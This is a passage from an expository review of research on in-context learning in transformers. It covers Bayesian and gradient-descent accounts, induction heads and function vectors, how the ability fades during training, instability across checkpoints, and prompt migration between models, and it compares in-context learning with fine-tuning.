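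Another test uses a property that every Bayesian learner must have when the order of the demonstrations carries no information. If the next demonstration is drawn from the learner's own predictions, the learner's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities it would hold after seeing that demonstration. In the flipped-label example, the model starts by giving a flipped label a probability of 18%. The next demonstration has an 18% chance of being flipped, which would raise the probability to 50%, and an 82% chance of being ordinary, which would lower it to 11%. The average is 0.18 × 50% + 0.82 × 11%, or 18%. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites work that found evidence that language models violate this property and concluded that their in-context learning is not Bayesian. *AutoElicit* itself treats this as a question to test separately for each task.

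### Learning a new function from number pairs

If the layers of a network run a learning algorithm, the model should be able to handle functions that were not in its training data. That is hard to check with language, because nobody knows everything in the training text. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by training a transformer with 9.5 million parameters from scratch on only number problems. Each input was a list of 20 random numbers, and each output was a weighted sum of them. The 20 coefficients stayed the same throughout a prompt but changed with every new prompt, so the model had to work them out from the demonstrations.

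Without noise, 20 demonstrations are enough to determine 20 coefficients, so least squares, the standard way to fit a weighted sum to data, makes no error. The transformer's squared error, scaled so that always answering zero gives an error of 1, was 0.02 after 20 demonstrations and 0.0006 after 40.

Memorization can't explain this. The model saw about 32 million sets of coefficients in training, but even the best match among them would have left an error of about 0.2 on a new prompt. When Garg and colleagues trained on only 10,000 sets, the best match would have left an error of about 0.5, yet the model did about as well as before. The model also stayed accurate when they doubled the size of the new input or shrank it to a sixteenth. This is task learning in Pan and colleagues' sense, but only within the family of functions that made up all of the model's training.

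In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) proved that a transformer of modest size can carry out a step of either of two standard methods for fitting a weighted sum. They also compared trained models with textbook methods. On problems with eight coefficients and no noise, a 16-layer model made almost the same predictions as least squares. With fewer than eight demonstrations, many sets of coefficients fit perfectly, and the model's predictions matched those of the set with the smallest values.

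When the outputs were noisy, the transformer's predictions most closely matched those of ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients toward zero to avoid fitting the noise. The amount of shrinkage that matched best was the amount Bayesian statistics prescribes for that level of noise. The Bayesian and learning-algorithm accounts are compatible in this setting, because ridge regression is a procedure for computing the prediction that is best under Bayes' rule.

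Which algorithm best matched the model's predictions depended on the model's depth. Models with one layer came closest to a single step of gradient descent (though not very close), those with two to four layers to ridge regression, and those with eight or more to least squares. Akyürek and colleagues also trained small separate networks to read intermediate results from the model's hidden states. The summed products of inputs and outputs, which both textbook methods need early, became readable around layer 7 and the coefficients around layer 12, the same order in which the algorithms would compute them. But a quantity can be readable from a hidden state without the model using it, so this evidence is weaker than the match in predictions.

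### One attention layer as one gradient step

Gradient descent, which is also the method developers use to train networks, moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. Take a model with a single weight w that predicts w × x, and two demonstrations, in which an input of 1 has the output 2 and an input of 2 has the output 4. One step of gradient descent on the squared error changes w by

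Δw = −s × Σ (w × xᵢ − yᵢ) × xᵢ

where s is the step size. Starting from w = 0, with s = 0.2:

```
demonstration 1:   (0 × 1 − 2) × 1  =  −2
demonstration 2:   (0 × 2 − 4) × 2  =  −8
sum                                 = −10
new w:             0 + 0.2 × 10     =   2
prediction for 3:  2 × 3            =   6
```

An attention layer can reach the same answer without having any w to change. Attention compares the new token with each earlier one and adds up information from the earlier tokens in proportion to how well they match. Let the comparison be a multiplication of the two inputs, and let the information be the output of each demonstration:

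```
demonstration 1:   2 × (1 × 3)      =   6
demonstration 2:   4 × (2 × 3)      =  24
prediction for 3:  0.2 × (6 + 24)   =   6
```

Both calculations multiply the same numbers and only group them differently. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) proved the general version for inputs and outputs with any number of dimensions. Their proof is for linear attention, which leaves out the softmax. The softmax normally turns the comparisons into positive shares that add up to 1.

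They then checked whether training finds this solution. A single layer of linear attention, trained on problems with ten demonstrations, made nearly the same predictions as one gradient step with a well-chosen step size. After a simple rescaling, its weights could be averaged with the hand-built ones without loss of performance, so the two layers were similar in their weights as well as their predictions. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) studied such a layer theoretically in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*. According to the summary in Ott's master's thesis, *Context Collapse* (2025), they found that the best possible weights carry out one gradient step, adjusted to the typical spread of the inputs.

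Deeper models outperformed plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Von Oswald and colleagues could match them only with a modified version of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step. The agreement with gradient descent was worse when they restored the softmax and the other parts of a standard transformer.

Gradient descent on all the demonstrations at once adds up their contributions, so their order doesn't affect the prediction. The prediction is much less stable when the inputs change in size, because the trained layer has a fixed step size. A step of 0.2 gives the exact answer for inputs of 1 and 2. If the demonstrations instead have inputs of 2 and 3 and outputs of 4 and 6, the rule is still "double the input", but the same step moves w to 0.2 × (8 + 18) = 5.2, and the prediction for 3 becomes 15.6 instead of 6. Von Oswald and colleagues saw this kind of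 failure in both the trained layer and gradient descent, with errors growing quickly once the inputs exceeded the range used in training. Prompt length can also matter. For a two-layer model whose layers share the same weights, Ott proved that the best solution changes form once training prompts contain 15 or more demonstrations. A network can therefore run a real learning algorithm that is tuned to the prompts it was trained on.

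### How varied the training has to be

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, varied the number of different functions a transformer met in training. A model that could only recognise those functions would average their predictions, weighting each function by

exp(−(sum of squared misses) / 2σ²)

where a miss is the gap between an output in the prompt and the output that the function would have given, and σ² is the variance of the noise. Suppose training included only two functions, y = x and y = 3x, and the prompt follows y = 5x. The recogniser puts nearly all its weight on y = 3x, the nearer of the two, and predicts 9 for an input of 3, when the right answer is 15. More demonstrations only make it more certain of 9.

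Transformers trained on up to about 64 functions behaved like this recogniser, doing very well on the training functions and poorly on new ones. Above 64, they began to do better than the recogniser on new functions, and with enough training functions they almost matched ridge regression, which can fit any weighted sum. A second change came between 16,384 and 32,768 functions. Below that range, further training on the same functions moved the model towards the recogniser, and above it, towards ridge regression. Models with more layers needed more functions to cross the threshold, perhaps because they could memorise more.

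Raventós and colleagues call the second kind of behaviour non-Bayesian because the ideal Bayesian learner for their training data is the recogniser. But ridge regression is also Bayesian inference, with a prior that covers every possible weighted sum. Their result therefore contradicts the idea that a model's prior is a list of its training tasks, and is compatible with a broader prior. It also shows that, at least for number problems, the boundary between the two views of in-context learning can be measured by counting training tasks. No one has an equivalent count for a language model's training text.

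Variety in training also seems to help only with the kinds of variation it includes. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained a transformer on an even mixture of straight lines and sine waves. When the demonstrations came from a line or a wave alone, the model continued the pattern. When they came from a line and a wave added together, such as a wave that climbs from left to right, its predictions were erratic unless one of the two parts dominated. It also did badly on waves with frequencies that had been extremely rare in training.

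A person can easily see a climbing wave as a combination of two familiar functions. The transformer had learned to choose between the two families, but its training had never rewarded adding them. For anyone relying on in-context learning, this is more worrying than a plain inability to learn new functions would be, because the model's output did not indicate whether it could handle a given prompt.

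### Do language models use gradient descent?

All these networks were trained on prompts made of input-output pairs, whereas language models are trained on ordinary text. The proofs show that some set of weights makes a transformer perform gradient descent on its demonstrations. It does not follow that training on text produces such weights, as Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) point out in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*

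They give several reasons to doubt the second claim. The hand-built layer needs matrices that are almost all zeros. For a model the size of LLaMA-7B, more than 99.99% of the entries in two of them would have to be zero, and the real matrices are far denser. This objection is weakened by a point von Oswald and colleagues make: their construction fixes only the products of certain matrices, and much denser matrices can have the same product. Another objection is that GPT-J's in-context accuracy on news topics stayed about the same over a stretch of training in which its weights kept changing. An explanation that works for one special setting of the weights would have to be extended to every setting the model passed through during that stretch.

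Their strongest argument is about the order of the demonstrations. If in-context learning were equivalent to some algorithm, reordering the demonstrations would have to affect both in the same way. Reordering has no effect on full-batch gradient descent, but it does change a language model's output. So in-context learning isn't exactly full-batch gradient descent.

The argument doesn't rule out versions of gradient descent that process one demonstration at a time. Suppose two demonstrations conflict, with an input of 1 labelled 2 in one and 0 in the other, and the step size is again 0.2. If the 2 comes first, w rises to 0.4 and then falls to 0.32. If the 0 comes first, w stays at 0 and then rises to 0.4. The later demonstration counts for more, as in the recency effects seen in language models. Shen and colleagues compared in-context learning with gradient descent, including variants of it,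 on LLaMA-7B. Across several datasets and numbers of demonstrations, they found that the two changed the model's output probabilities differently. They concluded that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

### Demonstrations as a temporary change of weights

A broader theoretical result doesn't depend on gradient descent. In a transformer block, an attention layer gathers information from the context and passes it to a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that adding context to the prompt has the same effect on the block's output as leaving the context out and changing the feed-forward network's weights.

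The core of the algebra is short. Let W be the first weight matrix of the feed-forward network, a the attention output for the new input alone, and b the attention output when the demonstrations are also in the prompt. Then

W b = (W + ΔW) a, where ΔW = W (b − a) aᵀ / (aᵀ a)

If W, a and b were the single numbers 3, 2 and 4, the demonstrations would raise the result from 3 × 2 = 6 to 3 × 4 = 12. A network without demonstrations would also produce 12 if its weight were 6 instead of 3. ΔW is a rank-one matrix, so it can change the output in only one direction.

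Because this identity is exact, it holds for any context, including random text and misleading demonstrations, so it doesn't guarantee that the altered weights are better. The change in weights also depends on the new input. If the next review produced a = 1 and b = 3, the weight would have to be 9, whereas fine-tuning makes one change that applies to every review. The identity does weaken one argument from the first section, that learning requires a change to the weights. For any single input, a network with fixed weights and some demonstrations can behave exactly like a network with different weights, so the definition of learning has to depend on something other than behaviour, such as whether the change lasts.

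The original proof describes a simplified block. In *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Innocenti and Achour (2025) extended it to every position in the text, to later blocks, and to blocks with normalisation, a standard component that rescales the activations. They tested the result on small regression problems and described large models as the next step.

Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, dropped another convenient assumption, that the demonstrations in a prompt are independent of each other. For linear attention, they derived how many independent demonstrations a prompt with L related ones is worth:

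effective number = L × (1 + ρ) / (k + ρ)

Here ρ is the variance of the noise in the outputs, and k measures how strongly the inputs are related to each other, with k = 1 when they are independent. Suppose a prompt has 60 demonstrations whose inputs form 30 identical pairs, so k = 2. Without noise, the 60 demonstrations are worth 60 × 1/2 = 30, because the repeats add no information. With ρ = 1, they are worth 60 × 2/3 = 40, because a second noisy output for the same input adds some information.

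Demonstrations related to the new input reduced the error much more with ordinary softmax attention than with linear attention. That fits the experiments in which choosing similar demonstrations helped language models classify bank customers' questions. Most of the theory concerns linear attention, so it may miss an important part of what real transformers do.

### Induction heads and function vectors

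The third line of research studies trained language models to find the parts responsible for in-context learning. Each attention layer contains several attention heads, which run in parallel.

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. If a text mentions "Kalamang grammar" and later reaches "Kalamang" again, the head raises the probability of "grammar". To find such heads, researchers give a model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again. During the repeat, they measure how strongly each head attends to the token that followed the current one the first time. Because the tokens are random, the model can't use ordinary knowledge of language to predict them.

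Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, argued that induction heads are the main source of in-context learning. Part of their evidence came from ablation, or disabling a component and measuring what the model can no longer do. In small models made only of attention layers, removing induction heads reduced in-context learning, while removing most other heads appeared to increase it. Their explanation for the increase is that some tokens can be predicted from either general knowledge or the context, so the context helps more when a model loses some of its general knowledge. A change in measured in-context learning therefore doesn't always mean that the removed head contributes to it.

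Copying alone wouldn't be enough to classify reviews. In the sentiment prompt from the first section, "Sentiment:" occurs four times before the new review's label, twice followed by "positive" and twice by "negative". A head that matched only the word "Sentiment:" would support both labels, regardless of the review's content. Its choice would depend on which label was more frequent or received more attention, which is closer to the majority label and recency biases than to sentiment analysis. To label the review correctly, the head would have to match on meaning, or other parts of the network would have to determine the sentiment.

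Function vectors are a candidate for that other part. Hendel and colleagues (2023) and Todd and colleagues (2024) discovered them at about the same time. The idea is that certain heads summarise the task as a pattern of activations, such as "give the opposite of this word", which researchers can extract from one prompt and insert into another. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, describe how to find the heads:

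1. Run the model on many prompts for one task, and record each head's average output.
2. Shuffle the labels in the prompts, so that the demonstrations no longer show the task properly.
3. Replace one head's output on a shuffled prompt with its recorded average, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.

If the probability rises from 0.10 to 0.18, the head scores 0.08. A task's function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the highest-scoring heads. In most of the 12 models that Yin and Steinhardt tested, adding this vector to the activations a third of the way through the network recovered most of the accuracy lost to shuffled labels.

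### Which heads matter more

Yin and Steinhardt compared the two kinds of head by disabling them in 12 base models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They disabled between 1% and 20% of a model's heads, starting with those that scored highest as induction heads or as function-vector heads, and compared the effect on accuracy with that of disabling the same number at random. In Pythia-6.9B, which has 1,024 heads, 2% is about 20. They averaged accuracy over 19 tasks, with 100 prompts per task and ten demonstrations per prompt.

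Yin and Steinhardt disabled a head by replacing its output with its average over all the tasks. The head still sends a typical signal, but with no information about the current prompt. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) uses a cruder method, setting the output to zero, which can also disrupt later layers that never receive zeros in normal use. Yin and Steinhardt tried both methods and reached the same conclusions.

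In the first round, both kinds of head seemed to matter. Disabling function-vector heads reduced accuracy the most, but disabling induction heads also reduced it more than disabling random heads did. However, a typical function-vector head also ranked higher as an induction head than about 90% to 95% of all heads. The top 2% of the two lists had no heads in common in seven of the 12 models, and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five. Some of the damage from disabling induction heads could have come from heads that did both jobs.

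The second round disabled one kind of head while leaving the top 2% of the other kind intact. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads now did about as little harm as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially, and the difference between the two effects grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

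The earlier work on induction heads had instead measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. When Yin and Steinhardt applied this measure to models with at least 345 million weights, the result reversed, and induction heads mattered more. Both groups of researchers called their subject in-context learning, but one measured how well a model uses a long text and the other measured how well it follows demonstrations.

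The way Yin and Steinhardt chose the heads favours function-vector heads in the comparison. They chose function-vector heads for their effect on answers to few-shot prompts, which is also what the experiment tested. They chose induction heads for how they distribute attention over random tokens, which has no direct connection to accuracy. They reduced the problem by choosing heads on 26 tasks and testing on others, so the heads can't matter only for the tasks used to choose them. Still, the experiment is better evidence that copying exact tokens contributes little to few-shot accuracy than that function vectors are the whole mechanism.

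### Copying and task inference in the same model

Both kinds of head exist in the same models, usually as separate components, with the function-vector heads slightly deeper in the network. In the second round, removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still hurt performance a lot, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that function-vector heads are just induction heads with an additional function. Yin and Steinhardt considered that idea but prefer the explanation that induction heads are a simpler precursor, since many function-vector heads began as induction heads during training.

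Copying can also be a step within a learning algorithm. The hand-built gradient step needs each input and its output in a single token, but a normal prompt puts them in separate tokens. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer model on normal prompts, the first layer appeared to copy each output into the same token as its input, and the two layers together performed as well as one gradient step. Removing the copying from such a model would destroy its ability to learn, even though copying alone would not explain what it learns.

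If a language model both copies labels and infers the task, its stability should depend on which has more influence on the answer. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* found that heads that read labels directly from earlier demonstrations are sensitive to position. An internal summary of the task might be more stable, because four film reviews illustrate the same task in any order. The inferred task would determine the answer for an easy review, but the last demonstration's label might change it for an ambiguous one.

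This would explain how rearranging the demonstrations can change individual answers while average accuracy stays the same, but it is still a hypothesis. The function-vector experiments can't confirm it because they average each head's output over many prompts, which removes most of the effect of any one order. Researchers could test it directly by extracting the vector separately for each order of the same demonstrations and checking whether it changes on the prompts where the answer does.

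## Is the ability stable during training and across model generations?

A model that can both copy labels and infer a task may rely more on copying at one point in training and more on inferring the task at another. Users of a finished model don't see this shift because its weights are fixed, but the next release has different weights and may respond differently to the same prompt.

### Training data that produce in-context learning

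OpenAI did not design GPT-3's training to reward following demonstrations, so the ability must have come from predicting ordinary text. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, looked for its source in the statistics of language. Rare words tend to come in bursts. "Kalamang", for example, is missing from almost every document but appears hundreds of times in one. A model has few chances to memorise facts about such a word, so it does better by using the earlier text in the document.

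They tested this idea by training small transformers on images of handwritten characters. Each prompt had eight demonstrations, each pairing an image with a numerical label, followed by a new image to label. Every character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could either memorise the labels or find the matching character in the prompt and copy its label. In the bursty prompts, the new image's character appeared three times among the demonstrations.

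To test in-context learning, the researchers used characters that had never appeared in training and labelled them 0 or 1 at random, so memory could not help and guessing would score 50%. To test memory, they kept the training labels but left the character to be classified out of the demonstrations.

In-context learning improved as the share of bursty prompts rose, and as the number of different characters grew from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer. It also improved when a character could have different labels in different prompts. These changes generally made the models worse at memorising. The two abilities coexisted only when some characters were much more common than others, following

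frequency ∝ 1 / rank^α

With α = 1, the second most common character appears half as often as the most common one, and the tenth most common appears a tenth as often. Word frequencies in many languages are skewed roughly this much. At that setting, the models memorised the common characters and used the prompt for new ones.

LSTMs trained on the same data never learned in context, but they did better than transformers on Xie and colleagues' artificial language. Whether in-context learning needs a transformer therefore seems to depend on the data.

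### Fading with longer training

Chan and colleagues usually stopped training after about 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) continued similar runs for up to 50 million steps. In-context learning peaked and then slowly disappeared. The models' error on the training task kept falling, so a developer who watched only that error would have missed the decline.

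Making the network deeper did not consistently help, but widening it or training it on more characters slowed the loss of the ability. A skew of α = 1 delayed the whole process, and at α = 2 in-context learning never appeared. The most effective remedy was a penalty on large weights, which at the right strength prevented the fading for as long as the researchers trained the models. However, the models trained with that penalty memorised little or nothing.

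The ability also faded when the researchers replaced the images with token representations from Meta's LLaMA models, though they did not train a language model. They suggest that the large vocabulary and skewed word frequencies of real text may explain why nobody had reported such fading in a language model.

### Why the ability appears and then fades

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) reproduced the fading in a network with two attention layers, using prompts with two demonstrations. In-context learning gave way to a strategy that relied on both memory and the prompt. The network had memorised each character's label, but it could use that knowledge only if the label appeared somewhere in the prompt. The label could be beside the wrong character.

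Suppose a network always saw character X labelled 24 and character Y labelled 25 during training. A test prompt swaps the labels in its demonstrations and then asks about another X. A network that follows the demonstrations answers 25, and one that relies on memory answers 24. At the peak of in-context learning, the network mostly followed the demonstrations, but by the end of training it almost always gave the memorised label. In this small version of the flipped-label experiment, the result depended only on how long training had lasted.

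Both strategies used the same second layer, which copied a label from the prompt to the answer. Inserting the second layer from the end of training into earlier versions of the network hardly changed their behaviour. The strategies differed in how the first layer prepared the labels. Early in training, it attached information about each image to the label that followed, so the second layer could find the label next to an image that matched the new one. Later it stopped doing this, and the second layer picked the label that training had associated with the new image.

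This sharing helps explain why in-context learning appears. Networks trained only on prompts that required it learned very slowly, but they learned quickly if the researchers gave them the second layer of a network that had already settled on the memory-based strategy.

The researchers summarised the competition in a small mathematical model. In simplified form,

loss = (E₁ + μ) × E₂ + α × overlap

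where E₁ is the error of in-context learning, E₂ is the error of the memory-based strategy, and the last term penalises the network for keeping both (α here is the strength of that penalty). The constant μ is a slight disadvantage of in-context learning. Suppose μ is 0.1, both errors start at 1, and there is no overlap. Perfecting in-context learning cuts the loss from 1.1 to 0.1, but only the memory-based strategy can remove the last 0.1. In-context learning has less to learn, so it comes first and later gives way.

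In-context learning should last if μ is zero. The researchers guessed that its disadvantage came from having to match two different drawings of the same character, so they put the exact image from the question among the demonstrations. In-context learning then persisted in the small network, and in a 12-layer network for as long as they trained it. This successful prediction is better evidence for the account than the equation's fit to the original curves.

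*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) offers another explanation, which applies to models trained on a limited set of tasks. Memorising those tasks is the best way to reduce the training error, but a half-learned version of the memorising solution happens to resemble the general one. On this view, a model generalises early because it has not yet fitted its training tasks closely. The same pattern appeared in Raventós and colleagues' number problems, where longer training on too few functions moved their transformers towards recognising only those functions.

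In-context learning ability has fluctuated during the training of real language models. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2024) tracked task recognition and task learning in eight models as they trained. The two abilities competed at times in all eight, and for more than half of training in some.

### Sudden switches in large base models

The most striking instability comes from *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, published in September 2026 by Jiaxin Wen and three colleagues. They tested checkpoints, the copies of a model's weights that developers save during training, from two families of open models. OLMo3 has versions with 7 and 32 billion weights, and Apertus has versions with 8 and 70 billion. One of their prompts, shortened and without its question-and-answer markers, looks like this:

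```
8 − 7 = 1
1 + 1 = 2
192 − 189 = 3
68 − 60 =
```

The correct answer is 8, but the earlier answers increase by one each time, which suggests 4. The actual prompts had 32 demonstrations, so the pattern suggested 33. OLMo3-32B scored 81% after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Between the first two checkpoints, the model trained on only about 1% more text.

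Other tests set up the same kind of conflict.

| Test | What the demonstrations show | New input | Tempting answer | Intended answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successive answers | Sums with the answers 1, 2, 3 and so on | 68 − 60 | The next number | 8 |
| Repeated answers | Equations that all have the answer 83 | −25 = −41 + a | 83 | 16 |
| Flipped labels | Favourable reviews labelled negative, and the reverse | A favourable review | Positive | Negative |

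The flipped-label test covered eight sets of sentiment and topic labels, with 24 to 100 demonstrations per prompt. Models repeatedly switched between giving the flipped labels and the ordinary ones. On IMDB, a collection of long film reviews, the small models consistently gave the ordinary labels, while the large ones often gave the flipped ones.

The repeated-answer test used algebra, logic, short computer programs and letter counting. OLMo3-7B stayed near 0% on letter counting throughout training. OLMo3-32B worked out the correct answer more often, but its performance could also collapse suddenly. Copying the repeated answer is harder to justify here than copying the eight "cat" labels in *In-Context Fixation*, because every question states which calculation to do.

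The larger models did better after the same amount of training text, but they also used more computation per token. At equal total computation, they had no advantage. So a developer with a fixed computing budget can't count on a larger model to solve the problem.

### Did the checks rule out simpler explanations?

The same models showed no comparable swings on ten common datasets, including tests of sentiment, mathematics and general knowledge. Noise that affected every measurement would have appeared there too. Because these scores stayed steady, a developer who tracked only standard benchmarks could miss the switches.

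Accuracy can exaggerate a small change, since a model that moves from 51% to 49% confidence in the right answer goes from right to wrong. Wen and colleagues therefore also measured the probability of the correct answer minus that of the incorrect one. This difference also fluctuated, so the choice of metric did not cause the fluctuations.

The remaining possible explanation for the swings was that the weights jitter during training. The researchers trained a checkpoint of OLMo3-32B for one more step, in some cases with a very large adjustment, and its answers barely changed. They also averaged the weights of five consecutive checkpoints, which should cancel fluctuations around a stable solution, but this only reduced the swings. The one-step test is the weaker of the two because many steps separate neighbouring checkpoints, so it rules out jitter from one step to the next but not a slower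 oscillation.

The researchers suggest that general and shallow solutions compete for limited room in the network, and that the text in each stretch of training determines which prevails. In a small experiment, they continued training OLMo3-32B on text chosen from stretches that had favoured one behaviour or the other. The model's score on the successive-answer test then settled in the intended direction, while randomly chosen text left it unstable. This is good evidence that the data matter, at least for that test.

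They call the phenomenon "mode-hopping", but their correlations suggest that the changes are more local than a switch in how the whole model works. Across checkpoints, flipped-label scores on SST-2 and IMDB correlated at only 0.43, although both datasets cover the sentiment of film reviews. The correlation between sentiment and topic tasks was close to zero. A checkpoint that ignores flipped labels on one task may follow them on another, so one test is not enough to show that a checkpoint is good at in-context learning.

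All these tests used base models and prompts built to mislead. A user's consistent, correctly labelled film reviews wouldn't mislead the model in this way, and the steady scores on ordinary datasets suggest that the switches would rarely affect her. Still, differences between checkpoints can survive later training. The researchers gave the same further training to two OLMo3-32B checkpoints, one that had done well on their tests and one that had done badly. After training on mathematics, the stronger checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA's science questions and the weaker one 29.8%. After general training that included safety examples, they scored 53% and 21% respectively on resisting attempts to start a harmful answer on the model's behalf. Neither comparison measures how well the finished models follow demonstrations, and the base models' results alone aren't enough to infer it.

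### How long findings about released models last

Most of the evidence about demonstrations comes from models that developers have since replaced. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, measured how quickly such evidence ages by retesting 50 widely cited findings about language models. They used 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they repeated the same test on all the models and fitted a trend to

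relative effect = effect in newer models / effect in the original paper

A finding counted as expired if the trend had fallen to 0.2 of the original effect or below by the end of September 2026. For example, a 2023 study found that 55% of the citations ChatGPT supplied were invented. If the effect is that percentage, the finding expires once the trend reaches 11%.

By this measure, 44% of the findings had expired, 34% had weakened, 16% had persisted and 6% had grown stronger. Most of the expired findings concerned failures of ability, such as miscounting letters or missing facts in the middle of a long text. Findings about preferences and judgement lasted better. For example, the tendency of models acting as judges to favour their own answers had grown stronger.

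None of the roughly twenty findings that Queen and Zou describe in their overview concerns demonstrations or prompt format, so their percentages don't directly measure how many results on label flipping or example order still hold. The closest is the expired finding about facts in the middle of long texts. It gives some reason to expect newer models to make better use of long prompts, although finding a stated fact is easier than inferring a rule from hundreds of examples.

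The classification also describes a trend across models, so an effect that has expired on average can still be strong in some of them. Anyone who depends on a particular model therefore has to test it.

### Are larger models more robust?

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, tried to prove that they are. They analysed a single layer of linear attention that fits weighted sums to number pairs, and considered what happens when the tasks differ from those the model expects. They derived a limit on the worst-case error:

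worst-case error ≤ ordinary error + C₁ρ√(d/m) + C₂ρ²/√N + a remainder that shrinks as 1/N

Here ρ is the size of the shift, d the number of inputs, m the size of each attention head and N the number of demonstrations. C₁ and C₂ are constants. If the typical task changes but the variety of tasks stays the same, ρ is the distance between the old and new average coefficients.

The paper concludes from the term with m, the head size, that the largest shift a model can tolerate grows with √m, so quadrupling the head size doubles the tolerated shift. In simulations with head sizes from 4 to 1,024, the tolerated shift grew roughly as m to the power 0.45, close to the predicted 0.5.

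The formula supports less than the paper's title implies. The term C₂ρ²/√N doesn't depend on m, so it eventually limits the tolerable shift however large the heads become. If ρ doubles, keeping this term constant takes 16 times as many demonstrations, not four times as many, as the paper's claim that the number of extra demonstrations grows with ρ² would imply. Adding demonstrations also doesn't reduce the term with m. The formula is only an upper limit, so a small model might do much better than it suggests. Tests on 21 real models with 0.1 to 7 billion weights agreed with the theory only broadly, and size could make models robust only if they were already capable of in-context learning.

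Evidence from older released models is less encouraging. In *Robustness Over Time*, Liu and colleagues tested successive versions of GPT-3.5, Llama and Qwen on inputs altered to cause mistakes. They found that upgrades did not significantly improve robustness overall, and that larger models were not reliably more robust, especially in the Llama family. One version of GPT-3.5 was better than adjacent versions at refusing harmful requests but worse at classifying altered inputs.

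These results are compatible with the finding that larger models are usually less sensitive to the order of demonstrations, because the tests altered the inputs in a different way. Robustness to one kind of change can even conflict with robustness to another, since a model that readily follows flipped labels may also follow labelling mistakes.

### Moving a prompt to a new model

Users can't always avoid new models by staying with an old one. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that its team could no longer query ten of the 15 models named in the study when they checked in August 2026. One of the ten was Gemma-3-12B, whose weights are public, so anyone with a copy and suitable hardware could keep using it, but users of a closed model can't run it themselves.

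*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested prompts tuned for one model on other models. On 559 chess puzzles, average accuracy rose for 31 of the 49 pairs of models, fell for 16 (about a third) and stayed the same for two. A prompt from a weaker model, for example, raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 14.49% to 17.59%. The tuned prompts thus often contained generally useful advice, though some of the changes in accuracy may be due to chance, since the counts include differences of any size.

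A prompt can also transfer well without any changes. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes moving a question-answering prompt tuned for Claude 3 Haiku to other models, including Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. The unchanged prompt worked surprisingly well, and neither manual nor automatic adaptation clearly improved on it. Some automatically adapted prompts reduced mistakes on the main test by making the model answer "I don't know" more often, but lowered accuracy on a second set of questions.

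Both studies measured whole prompts, so they don't show how well a particular set or order of demonstrations transfers. The older evidence on order is discouraging, since Lu and colleagues found almost no correlation between the best orderings for two sizes of GPT-3.

Testing for such problems takes time. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the software company Tursio needed a couple of months to move its prompts to a new model for the first time. A more systematic procedure cut this to a couple of weeks. In this procedure, the company runs a set of test tasks on the new model, rewrites the prompts that fail, and repeats until all the tasks pass. It then checks its current workload and adds tests for anything that breaks. Some applications depend on demonstrations that contradict ordinary usage, such as a private filing scheme that gives familiar words new meanings. Their test sets need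 cases where the demonstrations and ordinary usage lead to different answers, because a model that ignored the demonstrations would still pass the other cases.

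## Is in-context learning more dependable than fine-tuning?

A developer who has to retest her prompt whenever the model changes might consider fine-tuning instead. Fine-tuning stores the task in the weights, so she wouldn't have to choose or order demonstrations for each query. But training also involves chance, and we learn little from comparing the two methods unless both start from the same model and the same examples. Several early studies did not meet this condition.

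### The early comparisons

In *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned T0, an instruction-tuned model with 11 billion weights. They kept those weights fixed and trained a small set of added numbers that scale the model's activations. On nine datasets absent from T0's earlier training, the fine-tuned model scored 72.4%, compared with 66.6% for the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 with demonstrations in its prompt.

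Both methods used the same number of examples, 20 to 70 per dataset, but different models. T0 scored 66.9% with no examples, so it already matched GPT-3 before fine-tuning, which added 5.5 points. T0 did worse with demonstrations than without them, so fine-tuning clearly worked better than in-context learning for that model, though T0 was designed for zero-shot use.

The comparison of computation has a similar problem. For a typical query, GPT-3 processed 41 demonstrations of 98 tokens each, plus 103 tokens for the new input and its possible answers. Liu and colleagues estimated that this took more than a thousand times the computation of a query to the fine-tuned T0. Caching the demonstrations would reduce that by a factor of about 40. The remaining factor of about 30 comes from the size and design of the two models, not from in-context learning.

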